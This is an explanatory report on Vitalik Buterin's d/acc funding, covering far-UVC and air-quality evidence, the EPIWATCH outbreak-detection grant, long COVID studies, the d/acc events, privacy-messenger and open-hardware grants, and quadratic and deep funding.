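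*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* reports more encouraging results from a six-month trial in care homes. Across all groups, residents had 690 infections that needed hospital treatment over 94,235 resident-days. Homes with far-UVC lamps had fewer such infections than those without. But the researchers did not assign the lamps at random, so the homes may have differed in other ways. The link between lamps and fewer infections was stronger in homes with lamps only in the common rooms than in homes that also had them in residents' rooms. Extra lamps in bedrooms might add little if most infections happen in common rooms, but they should not make the result worse. This suggests that chance or differences between the homes account for at least part of the effect. The researchers call for a large randomized trial.

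Cleaner air might prevent infections even if the effect is hard to detect in a trial. A care-home resident can still catch a virus from a nurse leaning over the bed or from a visitor in an untreated room, and each such infection makes the trial's two groups look more alike. The equation predicts the risk from one room's air, so a reduction from 22% to 4% there might mean a much smaller reduction in all the infections a person gets in a year. That total matters to someone deciding whether to buy the lamps, and the trials so far do not establish that it falls by a worthwhile amount.

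### Ozone and cost

Far-UVC breaks up some of the oxygen in the air, producing ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. Ozone can react with vapors, such as those from cleaning products, to form fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured both ozone and particles while running commercial lamps in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour. Ozone has more time to build up in poorly ventilated rooms, which are also where the lamps should do the most good.

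One way to limit the ozone is to bring in more outdoor air while running the lamps, though this gives up part of the energy saving. Another is to use conventional upper-room lamps, which emit at 254 nanometers and produce almost no ozone. They performed about as well as far-UVC in the test by Memic and colleagues, but they need a reasonably high ceiling and careful installation. Filters avoid the ozone problem and also remove smoke and dust.

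The argument about cost depends largely on the choice of lamp. The analyst Binder compared filters with a high-quality far-UVC lamp priced at $2,500. The reply *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* points to a $500 lamp with slightly higher output. Allowing for dimming, that lamp would provide an average of 9.8 equivalent air changes in a 75-cubic-meter room over 11,000 hours of use. Electricity adds only $16.50, so the cost is about $53 per equivalent air change over five years.

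In the earlier example, adding this $500 lamp to ordinary office ventilation would reduce the risk from about 20% to 3%. However, the figure of 9.8 comes from a computer model of the room and also assumes mixed air. The $500 doesn't include professional installation. The reply still shows that price is a poor reason to dismiss far-UVC, since a cheaper lamp changes the comparison fivefold.

### Measuring the air

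In Buterin's 2042 story, a personal AI uses readings from air testers and carbon dioxide sensors to recommend safe restaurants. Carbon dioxide is a useful sign of poor ventilation because people breathe it out, but filters and ultraviolet lamps do not remove it. A restaurant with good lamps could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

The uCritAir is a small air-quality monitor that doubles as a virtual pet. The American company Entropic Engineering makes it and publishes the design under a license that requires anyone distributing a modified version to share the changes. The Open Source Hardware Association certified it in January 2025 (OSHWA, *uCritAir*, 2025). The agenda for d/acc Day (2025) lists a talk on it by speakers from Entropic Engineering and 0xPARC, a cryptography research group.

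Neither the certificate nor the agenda names a funder. The talk connects the device with Buterin's d/acc program, but it is not evidence that Balvi paid for it. The monitor might help people notice stale air, though someone would still have to open a window or buy a filter. Researchers could check its readings because the design is open.

### EPIWATCH and the search for outbreaks

In May 2022, Balvi made its first large grant for outbreak detection, giving 4 million USDC (about $4 million) to the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Philanthropic People's *Vitalik Buterin Puts Money Against Disease* (2023) gives the amount as $5.3 million, but the Kirby Institute's *Major crypto gift to fund UNSW’s open-source artificial intelligence tool* (2022) makes clear that this is the value in Australian dollars. The project was named the Shiba Inu OSINT Initiative after the memecoin that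 funded it.

The money supports EPIWATCH, which Raina MacIntyre, an epidemiologist at the university's Kirby Institute, began developing in 2016. The software scans millions of news reports, social media posts and other public items, and uses AI to learn how much talk about illness is normal. It raises a warning when the pattern changes, for example if many people in one town start to mention a severe cough. The system cannot identify a virus, so health authorities have to investigate each warning. UNSW (2022) says the grant was meant to bring EPIWATCH to low- and middle-income countries and make it work in local languages.

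MacIntyre argues that EPIWATCH can overcome weak health systems and censorship because it does not rely on anyone filing a report. This is plausible where doctors are scarce but phones are common. It is less convincing where few people post online, or where a government suppresses official reports and also deletes posts about an outbreak. In the abstract for her Devcon talk *Dark winter* (2024), MacIntyre also warned of cover-ups after laboratory accidents and biological attacks. Public data would be especially valuable in those cases because the people who know most have reasons to keep quiet.

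Buterin supported the project partly because it is less intrusive than other kinds of surveillance, which he said are often available only to governments and "other high bidders". The term "open-source" means something different here than it does for vaccines. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information gathered from public sources. A system can use only public information and still keep its software and warnings private, so outsiders cannot tell from the label alone whether they can check how EPIWATCH produces its results.

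Its value depends mostly on how early it detects outbreaks and how often it is wrong. UNSW says it is much quicker than formal reporting by doctors and laboratories, but the announcement gives no lead times or false-alarm rates. If cases double every three days, a warning that comes a week earlier reaches health officials when there are about a fifth as many patients.

False alarms are hard to avoid because new outbreaks are rare. Suppose a system watches 1,000 districts, one of which has a real outbreak that week. If it detects that outbreak but wrongly flags 1% of the other districts, officials receive about eleven warnings, ten of them false. That may be fine if officials can check each warning by phoning a local clinic. If each warning requires a team to collect samples, officials may soon stop responding, and poorer countries would have the fewest teams to send.

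### Research on long COVID

Clean air and early warnings can prevent new cases of long COVID, but they don't help people who already have it. Balvi has also supported research on what causes the symptoms. Buterin is interested in viral persistence, the idea that some of the virus remains in the body after the infection seems to be over. He mentions early signs that persistent viruses may also contribute to Alzheimer's disease and suggests that, if so, removing them from all tissues may be key to solving aging. Each step is uncertain, especially the one from Alzheimer's disease to aging.

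*Activation of the Lectin Pathway Drives Persistent Complement Dysregulation in Long COVID* names Balvi in its funding statement. Complement is a group of blood proteins that attack microbes and cause inflammation, and the lectin pathway is one of the ways the body activates it. The study attributes a lasting disturbance of complement in long COVID to this pathway. Balvi supported only one of the fifteen contributors, through the PolyBio Research Foundation, which studies persistent infections. Other money came from British public funders and from Omeros, a company that develops drugs to block the lectin pathway and would benefit if the finding held up.

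A Dutch team reports a different possible cause in *Transfer of IgG from long COVID patients induces symptomology in mice*. IgG is the most common type of antibody in the blood. When the researchers gave mice IgG from people with long COVID, the mice developed symptoms, which suggests that some patients' antibodies are attacking their own bodies. The team had Dutch public funding and a grant from the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of researchers who have had long COVID. The funding statement doesn't mention Balvi, so the study counts as a result of Buterin's giving only if Balvi funded that grant.

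The possible causes of long COVID would need different treatments. Antiviral drugs might help if the virus persists, while patients with harmful antibodies might need a treatment that removes them, and others might benefit from a drug that suppresses the complement system. The causes could also be connected, since leftover virus might keep activating the immune system. A trial that gave everyone the same drug could miss a real benefit if only some patients had the problem it treats, so doctors would first need a test to identify those patients.

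## The d/acc gatherings and the grants for open hardware and privacy

Besides biology, Buterin has funded private messaging and set money aside for open hardware. Since late 2024 he has also hosted days of short talks where people from these fields can meet vaccine developers and clean-air researchers.

### From Bangkok to Buenos Aires

The first d/acc gathering, d/acc Discovery Day, took place on 14 November 2024 in Bangkok, at Devcon, the Ethereum Foundation's main conference. Buterin organized it with Vincent Weisser and two others listed in Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* only as Tim and Juan. It was a "community-led session", a half or full day that community experts organize on a subject of wider interest. The themes included pandemic prevention, brain technology and decentralized AI. Confirmed speakers included Shayne of Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and Jay Baxter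 of Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

In *The political economy of d/acc* (2024), the economist Eli Dourado argued that the question of who pays for defense is an old one. Economic history has many cases of private people providing public goods, and he thought the same tools might reduce the risks of AI without central control.

The English lighthouse is a textbook case, though not one from his abstract. Nobody can charge a ship at sea for seeing a light, but private owners built lighthouses and collected fees when ships came into port. They bundled the light, which they could not sell separately, with use of the port. A landlord can do the same with clean air by including it in the rent. This is harder with a published vaccine recipe, and harder still with protection from a dangerous AI, since there is no similar point at which to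 charge the people who benefit. Even the lighthouses depended on central authority, because their owners needed the Crown's permission to collect fees.

*d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended the day with half an hour of discussion. Robin Hanson is an economist and early advocate of prediction markets.

A second d/acc day followed in San Francisco in 2025, and a third in Taipei. The Taipei program leaned toward civic technology. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large, spoke early in the day. Later speakers came from Metagov, which works on the governance of online communities, and Openwater, which makes medical imaging devices.

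The Buenos Aires gathering on 19 November 2025 was part of Devconnect, Devcon's companion event week. Most of the morning was about computer hardware, especially trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that run a program without letting even the computer's owner look inside. People can use them to do private work on a stranger's machine, but only if they trust the chip's maker. One talk covered a way to hide which parts of memory a program reads, because the pattern alone can reveal what the program is doing.

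The afternoon sessions at d/acc Day covered long COVID, clean air, innovation policy in Bhutan and an Argentine project to reduce food losses. Buterin moderated a panel on the difficulties of building hardware in the open.

The next Devcon, in Mumbai from 3 to 6 November 2026, apparently had no d/acc day. Devcon (2026) lists nine tracks and four session formats, which no longer include the community-led session. Two of the tracks covered similar topics. For "Open & Verifiable Stack", Devcon invited talks on open-source hardware wallets, secure firmware and ways to check what is inside a device, and its suggestions for "Futures Worth Building" included local energy, distributed manufacturing, clean air and community laboratories. These were ideas for applicants, so they don't show which talks took place. Buterin spoke at the conference, according to Devcon's closing page.

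In the run-up to Mumbai, Invisible Garden and Valley of the Commons also used the name for their *d/acc Salon*, which invited builders and educators to turn the philosophy into projects for India. Buterin is not among its named hosts, and 24 people signed up.

Moving d/acc topics into the regular tracks may bring them a larger audience. But an epidemiologist is probably more likely to accept an invitation to a day about pandemics than to apply to a general Ethereum conference.

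### Whether the events joined separate fields

Buterin wrote that the Bangkok day got people from very different fields "to actually be interested in each other's work". He contrasted it with the long operas he had to sit through at school, which he found boring though he knew he was supposed to appreciate them. He thought that building this coalition was enough to show the idea's value.

The host wrote that impression of his own event less than two months later. The organizers had set a more testable goal, to inspire "actionable outcomes and potential projects". It is hard to find a grant or joint project that clearly began at one of the gatherings.

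Openwater comes closest to linking the gatherings with the grants. Gitcoin, which runs the grants program that Buterin once advised, lists the company as a Balvi grantee, and Openwater staff spoke in both Taipei and Buenos Aires. But Buterin praised its low-cost imaging tools in January 2025, before either talk. He hoped they could help treat tiny blood clots, lingering virus and cancer, and connect brains to computers. His interest in Openwater probably led to the talks.

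The uCritAir air monitor is another candidate, because a hardware company and a cryptography group presented it together. It received its open-hardware certificate in January 2025, two months after the Bangkok gathering, so most of the design work must have come earlier. The two groups may still have met through the events. Someone listed as "MP" spoke in Buenos Aires for both the monitor's maker and Vensa, an open-chip project, which suggests at least one person was already working across fields.

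### Session and SimpleX

In late 2025 Buterin gave 256 ETH to two messaging projects, Session and SimpleX Chat. The gift was worth roughly $500,000 to $700,000 at early 2026 prices. Neither project was on the agenda in Buenos Aires.

Most encrypted messengers hide what people write but leave a record, called metadata, of who writes to whom and how often. Metadata can be as revealing as the messages. For example, a journalist's source may be in danger as soon as someone learns that the two have been in touch.

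CryptoSlate's *Inside Vitalik’s 256 ETH grants* describes two different solutions. One is Session, whose users have a pair of cryptographic keys instead of a phone number. Each message passes through several relays, none of which can see both the sender and the recipient. Groups of computers called swarms store the encrypted message until the recipient comes online. Anyone who runs a relay must lock up money as a stake, which makes it expensive for an attacker to run a large share of the network.

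SimpleX has no permanent usernames or user numbers. Two people connect through a one-time invitation or QR code, which opens a channel with its own keys, unrelated to their channels with other contacts. Each user's contact list is stored only on their own device, and the servers that relay messages have no user accounts to link them to.

Both apps count as defensive in Buterin's sense because they make spying harder without giving anyone a new way to spy. Users also don't have to trust a company to resist a court order or a hacker, since the operators have little to hand over. Neither app requires a blockchain account, so the grants were not simply a way to promote Ethereum.

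The protection has limits, and criminals benefit from it too. Someone who can watch both ends of a Session route may be able to match messages by their timing. A SimpleX server can see the internet address of a device that connects to it, unless the user hides the address in some other way. Neither app helps someone whose phone is compromised, because spyware can read a message before the app encrypts it.

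### Open hardware and Vensa

In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ETH, then worth about $45 million, for open and verifiable software, hardware and biotech. Hardware matters because secure software needs a device that people can trust.

*Vitalik Buterin Sells ETH to Fund Ecosystem Initiatives* (Miller, 2026) reports that he had sold 17,196 ETH for about $35 million by 26 February. He sold 5% more ether than planned but received 22% less than the planned amount was worth in January, because the price had fallen from about $2,750 to an average of about $2,035. Miller reports that the money is for privacy and open-source development. The $35 million shouldn't be counted as grants, because the sales don't show how much he has since given away or to whom.

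Vensa, which presented itself in Buenos Aires as "the Open Silicon Ecosystem", works on one of the hardest parts of this program. A phone's owner can install open-source software but has to trust the chip's maker about the circuits underneath. With open silicon, the designers publish the circuit plans, ideally made with open design software, so that other people can look for mistakes or hidden back doors and adapt the design.

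Vensa supports chip-design workshops in Singapore in autumn 2026. Open Silicon SG, which runs them, teaches people to design a small circuit on a laptop and test how it works. Participants can submit their designs by 7 December to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many designs on one manufacturing run so that their designers share the cost. They should get their chips around June 2027.

Open Silicon SG credits Vensa as a supporter but doesn't say where Vensa gets its money. Buterin gave Vensa a place on his program, and its work closely fits the purpose of his 16,384 ETH, but neither fact establishes that he funds it.

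The workshops train designers, but they are still a long way from producing a secure phone, whose processor has billions of transistors. Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Someone has to compare the finished chip with the plans, which is easier for a small, simple chip than for a fast modern one. Open silicon is therefore likely to be useful first in devices with a narrow job, such as storing the keys to a digital wallet.

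### Quadratic funding

Buterin chose these grants himself, but he has spent years on methods that would let many people decide together. He helped to develop quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to small donations according to a formula. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its ideal total is:

Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The number of supporters matters much more than how much each one gives. One hundred gifts of $1 bring a project $10,000, because the square roots of the gifts add up to 100 and that sum is then squared. A single gift of $100 brings it only $100, so the sponsor adds nothing.

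Donors give too little to public goods because each usually counts only their own benefit when deciding whether to give another dollar. The square roots in the formula correct this. If S is the sum of the square roots of all contributions, one more dollar from donor i, who has given cᵢ, raises the project's total by about S/√cᵢ dollars. If an extra dollar of total funding is worth vᵢ to that donor, they keep giving until vᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or vᵢ = √cᵢ/S. These values add up to exactly 1 across all donors, so funding stops at the right amount, where one more dollar would be worth one dollar to the whole group.

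Real sponsors have limited budgets, so they scale the payments down. Suppose project A gets 100 gifts of $1 and project B gets four gifts of $25. Both have raised $100, but the ideal totals are $10,000 and $400, so the sponsor would have to add $9,900 and $300. If the pool has only $1,020, each project gets a tenth of its ideal payment, which is $990 for A and $30 for B. A still gets more than B, but the proof that each project gets the right amount no longer holds.

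The method also fails if one person can pretend to be many. A donor who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts raises the ideal total from $100 to $10,000. Organizers therefore need to check that donors are separate people, which is awkward for a community that values privacy.

Buterin also accepts the criticism that quadratic funding quickly turns into a popularity contest. Projects have to spend a lot of effort campaigning, and apps that people see every day do better than the software those apps depend on. He mentions the proverbial component that one person in Nebraska maintains unnoticed. The blockchain project Optimism avoids some of this by having a smaller group of experts reward work already done, but friends of the experts then have an advantage.

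### Deep funding

Buterin's own latest proposal is deep funding, which would ask jurors only which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and by how much. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Buterin concludes that people are bad at judging the value of something to the whole world.

The organizers convert the answers into shares. If A contributed twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, they should receive 60%, 30% and 10%. The organizers do this at every level of a "dependency graph", a map of which projects rely on which others. If a wallet app earns $10,000 and half of its value comes from a software library it relies on, the library gets $5,000, even if users haven't heard of it.

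A large graph has too many links for jurors to judge them all, so each juror gets a small random sample. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates all the links, and the organizers use the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Jurors can take their time over each question, a corrupt juror has very little influence, and no single AI company's model decides the result.

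This approach works well against the problem of forgotten components. It does less to prevent favoritism, because somebody still has to choose the jurors, and models trained on their judgments will copy any bias they share. It also suits software better than biology. A program comes with a list of the libraries it uses, but nobody keeps such a list for a vaccine or an air filter, and experts could argue for years about how much each earlier discovery contributed.

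No grant round for d/acc as a whole appears to have used either method so far. TheDAO Security Fund comes closest, since it pays for Ethereum's security and d/acc includes secure software. A group led by Griff Green of the donation platform Giveth launched it in January 2026. Its money comes from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum from which an attacker drained about $60 million in 2016. The community changed Ethereum's software so that investors could reclaim their money, but some 75,000 ETH from unusual cases remained unclaimed.

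Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) puts the pool at more than $220 million. The fund plans to keep most of this and spend the income from staking about 69,420 ETH, which means locking up the coins to help run Ethereum in return for a yearly payment. Another 4,600 ETH is available for immediate grants. Gitcoin expects the staking to bring in about $8 million a year, but at the price Buterin got for his own ether in February, the same return would be worth only $5–6 million.

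Separate operators will run the rounds, using quadratic funding, rewards for past work and ranked-choice voting. Buterin is one of seven curators who oversee the strategy, but the ether is not his and should not count toward his giving.

### Gitcoin's map and the case for vetting

Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin has tried to establish what d/acc includes in practice. His *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) sorts projects along two lines. One separates physical technology ("atoms") from digital technology ("bits"). The other, which Buterin had proposed a year earlier, separates what people need to survive from what helps them thrive. For instance, encrypted messaging is a digital tool for survival, and a community land trust is a physical way to thrive.

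The physical side includes Varro, a Balvi grantee that makes sensors for airborne germs, much like the pocket air tester in Buterin's 2042 story. It also includes RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions that a processor runs. Chip designers can use RISC-V instead of licensing a standard from a company such as ARM, but a company can still keep the design of its RISC-V chip secret.

Owocki finds that digital defenses are fairly mature while physical ones lag, and suggests that more money should go to the physical side. But a Gitcoin map may well overrepresent digital projects, which its makers know best. Even if the gap is real, a lack of money may explain only part of it. A programmer can release a new privacy tool in an afternoon, while PopVax had to wait a year and a half for a trial.

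The map also credits Balvi and Kanro, another of Buterin's funds, with giving out more than $400 million, about twice the $200 million Buterin announced in 2022 and 2023. Owocki gives no breakdown, and later in the same article he attributes the whole amount to Balvi, so the figure is not reliable enough to use as a total.

Five weeks after the map, Owocki (2026) complained in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc was still "a banner without an army". He argued that nobody had checked which projects were really defensive and that no organization was steadily directing money to the best of them. Buterin had noticed the first problem himself in some people who adopt the d/acc label but describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

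Owocki wants evaluators to ask whether the product works, whether it will stay defensive if it succeeds, and whether the project can support itself. Investors usually ask about the product and the business but not about defense. For every project on the map, he wants two sentences explaining what attack it guards against and how. Session would easily meet this requirement, but "decentralized AI" would need a much more specific description.

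His own examples suggest that the judgment is difficult and that a reviewer's approval could prove wrong a year later. He calls deepfake detection software "legitimately defensive" and thinks it could support a company worth billions. In the same article, he warns that people could use a detector to make better deepfakes by adjusting a fake until the detector accepts it.

Owocki recommends investment for companies that can earn money, donations for public goods, and a mix of the two for projects in between. Some of this funding already exists outside Buterin's circle. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, launched a similarly named program, "def/acc", in London in 2024.

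He also wants one organization to do the vetting, arrange the funding and become "the central coordination point" for the field. He writes that nobody else is in a position to do this, apparently meaning nobody but Gitcoin. The field does need vetting, but this part is also a sales pitch, and a single gatekeeper is an odd choice for a movement that wants to remove central points of control.

Owocki warns that a project with only one funder is fragile. Balvi's grantees have reason to worry about this, because Buterin could lose interest or run short of money. Owocki proposes the Ethereum community as the main funder, but it holds much of its wealth in ether, as Buterin does. The fall in ether's price in early 2026 reduced both the money from Buterin's sales and the expected income of TheDAO Security Fund.
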